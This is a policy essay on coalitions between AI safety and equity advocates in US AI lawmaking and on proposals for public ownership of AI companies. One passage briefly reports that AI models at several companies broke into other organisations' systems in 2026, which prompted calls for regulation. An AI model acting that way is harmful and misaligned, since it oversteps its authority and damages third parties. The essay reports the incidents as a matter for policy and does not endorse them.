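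The second half of Roytburg and Miller's claim is therefore stronger. People can't share decisions about a system that is beyond human control, so equity advocates depend on some version of the safety researchers' work succeeding. Safety researchers depend less on equity, because a small group could, in principle, keep an advanced system under control for its own benefit. Safety researchers who accept the theory of gradual disempowerment, or who count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, have their own reasons to object to that outcome. Those who worry only about AI escaping human control have much less reason to care which humans control it.

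## What alliances between safety and equity groups have achieved

A safety group that cares little about who controls AI may still need help from people whose main concern is who controls it. The safety group usually has money and researchers whom legislators take seriously, but few members and hardly any votes. Unions, consumer groups and churches have far more members, though few of them know how a regulator should test a frontier model. Both sides also make concessions to form an alliance. The safety group can no longer accept a law its partners would hate, and the partners have to sign warnings about extinction that some of their supporters find absurd.

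### The Senate vote of July 2025

The broadest alliance so far was formed to stop preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into President Trump's budget bill. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opponents who rarely agree on anything, including union leaders, Senator Bernie Sanders, the far-right broadcaster Steve Bannon, religious conservatives and 17 Republican governors. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

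That margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was, because nearly everyone joined the winning side once the ban's supporters saw that they lacked the votes. The left broadened the coalition, but Republicans could have passed the ban without a single Democrat, so the result depended on a few Republican rebels, including Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Ted Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn that would have shortened the ban to five years, but it fell apart after Bannon and others contacted her office.

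Those conservatives had their own reasons. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, feared the ban would undo a new state law protecting children. Greene called the ban a violation of states' rights. Some evangelicals object to any attempt to build something that could supersede people, and Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called AI one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". They distrust technology companies as much as the left does, but opposing the ban did not commit them to rules on discrimination, wages or ownership. Paxton, for example, wants Texas to keep its "light touch" regulation.

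By November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. In December, Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, so equity groups had at least as much to lose as safety groups. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

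### Federal safety duties in return for state powers

The 2025 ban offered safety groups nothing, so they found it easy to oppose. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that offered them something substantial. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, including those from models they used only internally. Fines could reach $1 million a day. A 100-day violation could therefore cost $100 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

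In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models. The federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would share in enforcing the new rules, an arrangement the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared to the one under the Clean Air Act.

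Later proposals asked the states to give up different things.

| Proposal | What safety groups would gain | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Nothing | Regulation of AI, for ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Published frameworks, audits, daily fines | Laws on developing AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, independent audits, incident reports, a government power to halt deployment | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, permanently |
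| Senate talks, September 2026 | A duty to prevent catastrophes, a government power to block releases | State AI laws, to an extent not yet settled |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 outline | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency powers | No power to adopt stronger rules |

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and groups representing industry and labour also objected. Brad Carson, head of the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but rejected the bargain, partly because states had already done more to protect children and consumers.

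Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks safety groups gave up real gains to keep their allies. He points out in *The Flood* that Trahan's draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws into federal law, made them easier to enforce and funded the government's own AI testers. ARI instead ran advertisements against Trahan that didn't mention these benefits and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The campaign began a few days before Trahan published the draft, which suggests that ARI would have rejected preemption on almost any terms.

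Leicht attributes the decision to a belief that later offers would be better and to commitments made during the 2025 fight. Child safety groups and unions would never trade state powers for narrow rules on frontier models, so a safety group that accepted such a trade would lose them as allies. Suppose a safety group values the new federal duties at 60 points and the state laws it would lose at 20, while its consumer partner values them at 10 and 50. The bargain would be a net gain of 40 points for the safety group and a net loss of 40 for its partner. If the bill has a 5 percent chance of passing, the safety group gives up an expected gain of only 2 points by opposing it, but could lose its partner for years by supporting it.

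Leicht concedes much of this. He says the bill was probably never going to pass and that neither tactical choice was unreasonable. He worries more about how Trahan's experience will affect the next legislator who wants to make frontier AI safe but disagrees with the coalition on privacy or copyright.

Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which limited preemption to state rules on catastrophic risk and left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but supported this bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode, the youth group that had sponsored SB 53, saw it as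 a step in the right direction, and Leicht himself thought it "actually worth going for". Trahan's office selected these reactions, but the new text does answer Public Knowledge's main complaint. Opposition from allies seems to have improved the proposal.

The improvement came with drawbacks. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would start at once and never expire, although the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to set up. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, preemption would survive, leaving neither level of government with rules. The new bill also updated only the parts of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department, so it did not update the separate title on the workforce, the part closest to an equity programme.

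The Senate held its own talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar to make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. Officials could stop an unsafe release, the developer could challenge them in court, and federal law would override state AI laws. On September 16 a coalition asked senators for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Signatories to the letter, which ARI (2026) published, include the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

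All the letter's signatories agreed that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". A consumer group's signature on that statement is remarkable and shows how much the safety side gained from the alliance. The letter does not mention discrimination, wages or data workers.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. The coalition deserves little credit or blame for this, because the senators disagreed among themselves and, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trump still opposed regulation. In November two Democrats and a Utah Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which accepts the coalition's main demand. Sara Jacobs, one of the three, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's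 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three were still collecting comments on the text.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Safety and equity groups also opposed the same company for different reasons. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later controlled a business that could take investors' money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. Former employees and prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, because the non-profit had a legal duty to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. More than 50 Californian charities, foundations and unions wrote separately, arguing that a charity's assets belong to the public and that OpenAI should not take them cheaply.

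The attorneys general could block the plan, which none of these groups had the power to do. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control, citing discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The two states accepted a revised plan that October. Under it, the non-profit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. But investors got ordinary shares without the old limit on their profits, and the boards of the non-profit and the company had almost the same members.

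The safety groups therefore got more of what they wanted than the charities did. The campaign probably helped, since OpenAI mentioned civic leaders, but the states had their own legal powers and Elon Musk was suing to stop the same plan.

OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's lawsuit to send subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, one of the organisers of the charities' campaign. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025 with a demand that covered his private messages to legislators about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was backing its critics. Encode denied that he funded it. OpenAI had some reason to ask, because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, but messages about a state bill had little to do with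 whether he was backing the group.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month, but they showed that joining such a campaign can be expensive. The cost of a subpoena is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a group with a handful of staff may have to hire a lawyer instead of a campaigner.

### Sanders and the rest of the left

Many people on the left would not join a campaign against superintelligence because they don't believe AI can do much. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* traces this view to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, which described language models as "stochastic parrots" that produce plausible text without understanding it. Left-wing magazines repeated the idea long after models began doing skilled work. If AI is only a confidence trick, legislators need to expose it and have little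 reason to regulate its abilities.

Sanders is the main exception. In April 2026 he brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol to discuss uncontrolled AI and called for a treaty against superintelligence that nobody could control. After models at several companies broke into other organisations' systems that summer, he wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, telling them to pause AI development and warning that he and his colleagues would act if they did not. He did not have a Senate majority to back the threat, and the companies did not pause development.

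In August, the same incidents prompted an argument that the organised left should take AI's capabilities seriously. It is based on the companies' negligence, without relying on claims about extinction. OpenAI had tools that could have detected its models' attacks but did not use them, and no law made it liable. On this view, only the left is willing to threaten the industry's profits, so it should regulate what models can do as well as where companies build data centres. The claim that existing bills are useless against such attacks goes too far. Trahan's June draft would have required developers to explain how they managed risks from models used internally, although an explanation alone would not have stopped an attack.

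An essay in Common Dreams directs a similar argument at unions, peace groups and climate organisations. It proposes halting only new data centres meant to train the largest models, and sparing those that serve hospitals or universities. The two sides would have to compromise on which data centres to oppose, because a town worried about local electricity bills does not care which model a data centre runs, while a safety group has no reason to oppose a hospital's computers.

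### Would a broad movement forget extinction?

Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks safety advocates can't win without people who have immediate grievances. He told Transformer that Congress will pass some law on AI, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says a persuasive argument will never match the industry's money and influence without constituencies behind it, and that people will turn out over jobs, surveillance and children. A march on Anthropic's office in March 2026, which asked companies to commit to a conditional pause, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

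Leicht expects such a movement to drop the concern that should be central to it, that a company could lose control of an advanced model. Child safety bills and bans on data centres attract crowds but would do little to prevent this. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, wrote in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the two sides don't even agree on how much water data centres use.

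Both sides appeal to public opinion. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters rated AI worse, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The table compares surveys by the Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It paraphrases the survey questions.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
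| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes; 9% preferred speed with fewer rules |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |
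| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025 report | 3,513 UK residents | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% said laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023 |

These majorities are large, but the wording of the questions leaves it unclear what people want. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, so someone who answered that rules matter may have been thinking of stolen passwords. Pew's question doesn't separate a fear of extinction from a fear of losing a job. The Future of Life Institute did ask about superhuman AI, but the institute campaigns against building it. None of the four questions measured how many people would change their vote over AI.

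Existential risk ranks low among people's worries. McCoy can conclude from this that safety advocates need allies, and Leicht can conclude that those allies will have other priorities.

The record since 2025 supports each of them in part. ARI's advertisements against Trahan, aimed at ordinary voters, left out the risks from frontier models, as Leicht would predict. The September letter to senators raised catastrophic and existential risk in its second paragraph and was signed by groups that had mostly worked on other issues. Coalitions seem to leave out existential risk when they address voters but include it when their lobbyists write to legislators. A coalition could work this way for years, but its voters might not defend the safety provisions if a legislator offered to trade them for a stronger child safety law.

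Leicht's alternative is to fund many separate safety groups, each able to talk to a different political camp. That would avoid tying the whole field to one alliance, but it would also let legislators pick whichever group asked for the least.

### Laws passed and laws prevented

Alliances have changed state law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight of frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 is the clearest joint achievement, because Encode sponsored it with an anti-monopoly group. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The allies could make companies keep promises that several had already made, but they failed to win SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

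The vote against preemption helped make even these laws possible, because the ten-year ban would have kept all three states from enforcing them.

In Congress, the alliances have so far only blocked legislation and improved draft bills. By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed neither preemption of state laws nor safety duties for frontier developers. A federal minimum standard would protect people in every state, whereas the current laws bind developers only because three states chose to act.

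Equity groups have gained less from these alliances than safety groups have. The three state laws deal mainly with catastrophic risk, and none of them gives a rejected job applicant a right of appeal. The preemption fight helped equity groups by keeping states free to pass laws against discrimination by AI, though a state such as Texas can still choose to pass very few.

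## Who should own AI and share its gains

A law against discrimination limits what companies may do with AI, but the same investors still own the systems and keep the profits. A reconstructive agenda would change who owns, governs and benefits from AI, as well as limit its harms. Suppose a city pays a company for a model that answers residents' questions about public benefits. The city can limit harm by making the company test the model for errors. If it runs its own model or acquires part of the company, it also gains a say over the price, the purpose and the profits. It would still need to test the model, because a city's model can be just as biased as a company's.

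### Two programmes and their quarrel about markets

Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, object to AI governance that is merely a "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending enterprise". Their alternative, power-sharing liberalism, comes from the political philosopher Danielle Allen. It starts from the claim that technology should help people flourish, which they can do only if they run their own lives. For that, people need protection from interference, a share in making the rules they live under, and enough economic security and influence to use those rights. Existing AI laws mostly protect people from interference, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and do much less to give them a share in decisions.

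Allen and colleagues give governments six tasks. The three defensive ones are to prevent harm, block bad actors and keep control of AI's emerging abilities. The other three are to invest in public goods, train people and strengthen democratic institutions. They regard the dispute over whether to focus on present harms or existential risk as a problem of organisation. In their view, a government could solve it by leaving present harms to existing agencies and creating a new body to watch for emerging abilities. Legislators would still have to divide the budget between the existing agencies and the new body.

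In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues are much more hostile to markets and set out an explicitly anti-capitalist programme. They presented it in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

Both programmes blame profit-seeking for some of AI's harms. Allen and colleagues often attribute these harms to a badly designed market that better laws could repair. For example, companies train models on material whose creators have no economic rights over the result, and a legislature could create such rights. They do not want the public sector to take over markets. Ericson and colleagues blame the pursuit of profit itself, which gives companies reason to exaggerate what AI can do and leave others to pay for the damage. They want regulators to be "sceptical, even antagonistic" towards capital.

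They also distrust fines, which large companies can treat as a minor expense. They would rather suspend a harmful system, force the company to redesign it or exclude the company from public contracts. The highest penalty under New York's RAISE Act is a tiny fraction of a large developer's revenue, which supports their complaint but shows only that the fine is too small. A fine of 10 percent of revenue would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue $5 billion. Losing public contracts is also a financial penalty.

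Ericson and colleagues' programme is more moderate than its label suggests. They call for limits on lobbying, disclosure of conflicts of interest and restrictions on moving between government and industry, which they note are already common elsewhere. They also want publicly funded laboratories, modelled on public broadcasters, and shared data and computing capacity for universities, cooperatives and civil society, but they don't propose taking over any existing AI company. Allen and colleagues also favour large public investments, so both groups could support a public computing cluster. They would probably disagree about whether start-ups should use it to build commercial products.

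Microsoft helped fund the research network behind Allen's paper, and foundations of the Wallenbergs, Sweden's leading industrial family, helped fund the anti-capitalist paper. Critics who distrust safety organisations because of their donors should apply the same test to these papers.

### Five ways to change ownership

The cheapest instruments build something new and leave existing companies alone. The others transfer or divide property that someone already owns.

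| Instrument | Legal step | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing capacity | A vote to fund it | $2.6 billion over six years for the US plan | US pilot opened in 2024; California's cluster depends on funding |
| Public model | Usually just a research budget | About $9 million in computing for Switzerland's Apertus, plus staff | Released in September 2025 |
| Antitrust separation | A court order or a new law | Little public spending, but perhaps years in court | Proposed in Sanders's bill |
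| Public equity stake | An act of Congress | Falls on shareholders, who would lose half their holdings under Sanders's bill | Bill introduced in June 2026 |
| Nationalisation | An act of Congress, with compensation | $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its offering price | Proposals only |

### Public computers and public models

California's SB 53 calls for a consortium to design the CalCompute cluster and report by January 1, 2027, but this provision takes effect only once the legislature funds it. The federal equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing time, data and training. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time donated by companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft.

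Public capacity is tiny compared with that of the leading companies. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full research resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they would spend $500 billion on their Stargate data centres over four years, which is $125 billion a year, almost 300 times as much. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Stargate among national AI programmes, although private investors were to pay for it.

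Chip counts show a similar gap. Switzerland's public supercomputer, Alps, has about 10,000 of the processors that train and run AI models. Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have well over a million by the end of that year. South Korea's plan with NVIDIA involves more than 260,000, but NVIDIA said only about 50,000 would go to the government's programme and most of the rest to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

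A public cluster can also make a government more dependent on private suppliers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes countries that provide land and electricity for "sovereign" AI while American companies provide chips, models and even training. NVIDIA has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and El Salvador has arranged to use xAI's Grok in its public schools. These countries may get useful services, but a supplier that controls the chips and the model can raise its prices or withdraw.

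Staffing is another weak point. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood (2024) responded to a 2024 proposal for the US government to build everything from chips to applications itself. He complained that such plans often rest on outdated ideas of how the industry works. In his notes on the proposal, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, he also called it absurd to expect "mission-driven" staff to work for less when leading laboratories pay so much. His objections are strong against a government that wants to match OpenAI, but much weaker against one with a narrower purpose.

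Switzerland's Apertus is an example of a narrower purpose. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, together with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

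6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a sixteenth of the 10^26-operation threshold in California's law. If renting chips for a training run at that threshold costs almost $140 million, renting them for Apertus would have cost about $9 million. Staff, data preparation and failed experiments would add to the cost.

Apertus was weaker than the best commercial models from the start, and a public model will soon have few users if nobody updates it. But many public services don't need the best model. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports an experiment in which such services ran on local machines, using modest computing power and budgets. A ministry with a working model of its own can refuse a supplier's price or terms, even if that model never matches the supplier's best product. If a public laboratory did reach the frontier,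 it would face the same dilemma over publishing its weights as Meta or any other open developer.

Governments can also gain some influence over the direction of AI research, without owning anything, by attaching conditions to money they already spend. Resilience's *Beyond AI Futurism* (2025), which proposes a European programme of antitrust, shared data and public models, cites research on Britain, where about a fifth of AI companies received public funding but only a seventh of all AI companies concentrated on solving a specific problem. A government could require companies that take its money to work on cutting emissions or improving health care, although companies with plenty of private capital could turn the money down.

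Public ownership can take the form of cooperatives as well as state ownership. In *Political Economy of AI Essay Collection*, Pascal summarises an essay in which Sarah Hubbard argues for cooperatives that own data or cloud services and share control among their members. A data cooperative could bargain over how developers use its members' work, but it would struggle to finance a frontier model because members can rarely raise billions of dollars.

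### Breaking companies up

Antitrust law can force a dominant company to sell part of its business or give up an investment. GZERO Media's *A web of antitrust woes* describes American, British and European inquiries into deals between large cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Britain closed its inquiry into the Microsoft partnership in March 2025 after deciding that it did not qualify for a merger investigation.

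US Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give every large AI company 90 days to separate from all other business, whether or not such cases succeed. An AI company could not lend to a business outside AI, own part of one or share directors with one. Google's parent would therefore have to separate its AI business from its search engine.

The bill defines an AI business to include data centres, chips, models and robots, so one company could still own all four. That would leave intact much of the control over infrastructure that worries Vertesi and colleagues. The bill would also forbid any "entity engaged in any business" outside AI from holding an AI company. Read literally, that would exclude pension and index funds, so the Federal Trade Commission would need a narrower interpretation. Ninety days is very little time to divide companies that share staff,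 contracts and computers.

A separation can lower prices and make one company's failure less damaging, but it doesn't give the public any shares or votes. It can also intensify the race between developers.

### Half the equity of every large AI company

Sanders's bill mainly aims to give the public a 50% stake in the big AI companies. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) traces the idea to the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed a tax that companies would pay in shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI was built from everyone's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, and that everyone should share the wealth it creates.

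The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would owe the public fund an equal number.

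The bill covers developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust that number every year as training became more efficient, which improves on California's fixed computing threshold. The revenue threshold is much cruder, because a company with $201 million in receipts would lose half its equity while one with $199 million would owe nothing. A growing competitor would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold, which would protect larger rivals that had already crossed it.

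Seven commissioners would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The bill gives them five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue the representatives for pursuing these goals at the expense of profit. A representative could, for example, vote to delay a model that would earn billions.

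### What each person would receive

The yearly payment per person is:

stake × company value × payout rate ÷ population.

A 50 percent stake in companies worth $2 trillion would be worth $1 trillion. A 4 percent payout from that stake would total $40 billion, or about $118 for each of 340 million people. The bill allows Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year.

The table uses Anthropic's current value of $1.5 trillion, based on the November offering price. OpenAI is harder to value. The State of AI's *Sam Altman's $42 Billion Offer to Make Washington Stop Asking Questions* (2026) valued a 5 percent stake at $42 billion in July, which implies $840 billion for the whole company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the public's half of the companies would be worth $7 trillion, which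 implies $14 trillion for all the companies together.

| Companies | Combined value | Public stake | Payment at 4% | Payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | $2 trillion | 50% | $118 | $147 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $2.34 trillion | 50% | $138 | $172 |
| All companies in Sanders's estimate | $14 trillion | 50% | $824 | $1,029 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $2.34 trillion | 5% | $14 | $17 |

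The arithmetic behind Sanders's promise of more than $1,000 each is therefore correct, but the promise depends mostly on companies other than the two best-known developers. It also assumes that share prices would hold up after the government took half of each company and appointed directors who could put other goals ahead of profit.

The companies would also need the cash. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from dividends, though Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he admitted many AI companies make no profit. Because private shareholders would receive as much in dividends as the fund, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to distribute a combined $117 billion a year to pay every American $172.

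The fund could raise money by selling shares instead. Roll Call reports that the bill would prohibit this, but its text only bars payments that would require a sale. LPE Project, which publishes left-leaning legal scholarship, thinks a fund this large could sell shares regularly without losing its influence. That would hold for the first few years, but if the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 percent after a decade.

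People's Policy Project (2026) separates Sanders's reasons into compensation for the material that trained AI, public influence over companies, and money for the public. The bill serves the last two much better than the first. It describes AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence", but it would pay only Americans. A Kenyan journalist whose articles helped train a model would receive nothing. The fund would move wealth from a few rich Americans to all Americans, but it would fall short under a definition of equity that includes fairness between countries, because it would leave out most of the people whose work Sanders wants to reward.

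### The smaller stake that companies prefer

Some AI companies also like the idea of public shares, but want to give up far fewer. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested that each leading company give 5 percent. President Trump has also shown interest. According to Fortune (2026), his commerce secretary supports a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary would put the shares towards Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

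A 5 percent stake in Anthropic and OpenAI would give each member of the public about $17 and very little control, while the companies could gain much more. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the two companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that had promised voters a yearly payment would have a new reason to protect the companies that funded the payment. Tech Policy Press warns that a state with AI shares might investigate the companies less aggressively or hesitate to break up a monopoly, and calls for a strict rule that public ownership brings no immunity.

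### Nationalisation

Full public ownership would end private control. The president probably couldn't order it alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. At the offering price, buying Anthropic alone would cost about $4,400 per American. Sanders avoids this expense by calling his transfer of shares a tax, but shareholders would almost certainly challenge that label in court.

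Some advocates of public ownership would wait until the companies are cheaper. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that taxpayers should own the industry if they have to rescue it after a crash. Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) make a similar proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Anthropic held a record share sale three months later, so investors have not yet rejected that company.

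A government that bought an AI lab could also get much less than it expected. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that researchers carry in their heads. The state can seize computers and model weights, but it can't force hundreds of specialists to keep working. If they left for a company abroad, the government could run the model but might struggle to improve it.

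Governments have many options between private ownership and nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it explains. The government could place officials inside a company, as it does with some weapons contractors, or decide which customers may use a model. These measures cost far less than buying the company and can give the state most of the control, but the profits stay private.

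### Would a state that lives on AI slow it down?

Sanders wants the public to be able to refuse dangerous developments and wants AI to pay for housing and health care. These aims can conflict. At $7 trillion, the fund would pay out $350 billion a year, or about 7 percent of federal revenue. If a pause cut the companies' value by 30 percent, the annual payment to each person would fall by $309, and a family of four would lose more than $1,200. Members of Congress would hear about that loss immediately but would not see a disaster that the pause had prevented.

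Senator Bernie Sanders holds up Norway's oil fund as a model, but Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders treat it as a warning in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good. But We Think This Is Better* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has discouraged it from acting on climate change, and that American public pension funds also put returns ahead of the public interest.

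Norway's fund invests oil money in thousands of foreign companies, so a fall in the oil price doesn't destroy what the country has already saved. Sanders's American fund would lack this protection because it would start with only AI shares. Its managers could sell some and buy shares in other industries, but each sale would give up votes in an AI company. The fund therefore couldn't fully protect the public's income from an AI slowdown while keeping the votes it would need to cause one.

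Alaska has a smaller version of this problem. Its oil fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and politicians who cut the payment take a political risk. Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half in 2016, and Mike Dunleavy won the office two years later after promising to restore it. This is good evidence that voters defend a dividend once they have one, but weaker evidence that they would oppose safety rules, since Walker cut the payment directly to save money.

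Congress could reduce the pressure by changing the formula. Sanders's bill bases each year's payment on the fund's average value over a single year, so a crash would quickly shrink households' payments. With a five-year average, a 30 percent fall would reduce the next payment by only 6 percent, or $62. Congress could also spend the money on projects it can finish or postpone, such as new housing, rather than rely on it for salaries and pensions.

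### Who would control the public's shares

Seven commissioners in Washington, all appointed by the president, would cast the public's votes. The president would choose them from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. A party that held the presidency and both chambers would write every list, though Sanders's office calls the names bipartisan. For five seats, the majority leader or speaker would have to consult a senior member of the minority party. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, but the other three could be independents sympathetic to that party.

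The bill would let the president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but that may offer little protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court gave the president control over firing the heads of independent agencies. If courts applied the ruling here, the president could immediately fire a commissioner who resisted the White House.

Sanders describes equal representation on each board, but the bill could give commissioners more than half the seats. It requires them to elect as many directors as their shares allow. Because many small shareholders never vote, a 50 percent holder could often win every seat in an ordinary election.

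The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a president could use those seats. When the company refused to drop its limits on military use, the government had to threaten it from outside. If the public fund had owned half of Anthropic, the administration could have pressed the fund's commissioners to replace the directors who supported the refusal. NetChoice, an industry lobby group, warns that a federal stake would give the state hidden influence over the answers people get from AI models. The group represents companies with an interest in avoiding a tax, but a government-appointed director could ask a company to change how its chatbot discusses an election.

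Some supporters of nationalisation reply that the president controls AI already. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its best models in June although it owned no shares in the company, and the administration has kept its rules for new releases secret. Sanders's commission would at least have to publish its votes every quarter, which would be an improvement, but those records would not show whether the White House had telephoned a director.

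Critics of public shares seem to fear opposite things, some that the government will be too lenient with the companies it invests in and others that it will dictate to them. Michael Bloomberg, in a column reported by Fortune, warns of "cronyism" because a regulator that becomes an investor starts to care about profit. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, cited in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, adds that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and can sue them. Which danger is greater depends on the size of the stake and whether it carries votes. A small stake without votes gives the government a reason to be lenient but no new means of control, while a large one with votes makes political interference much easier.

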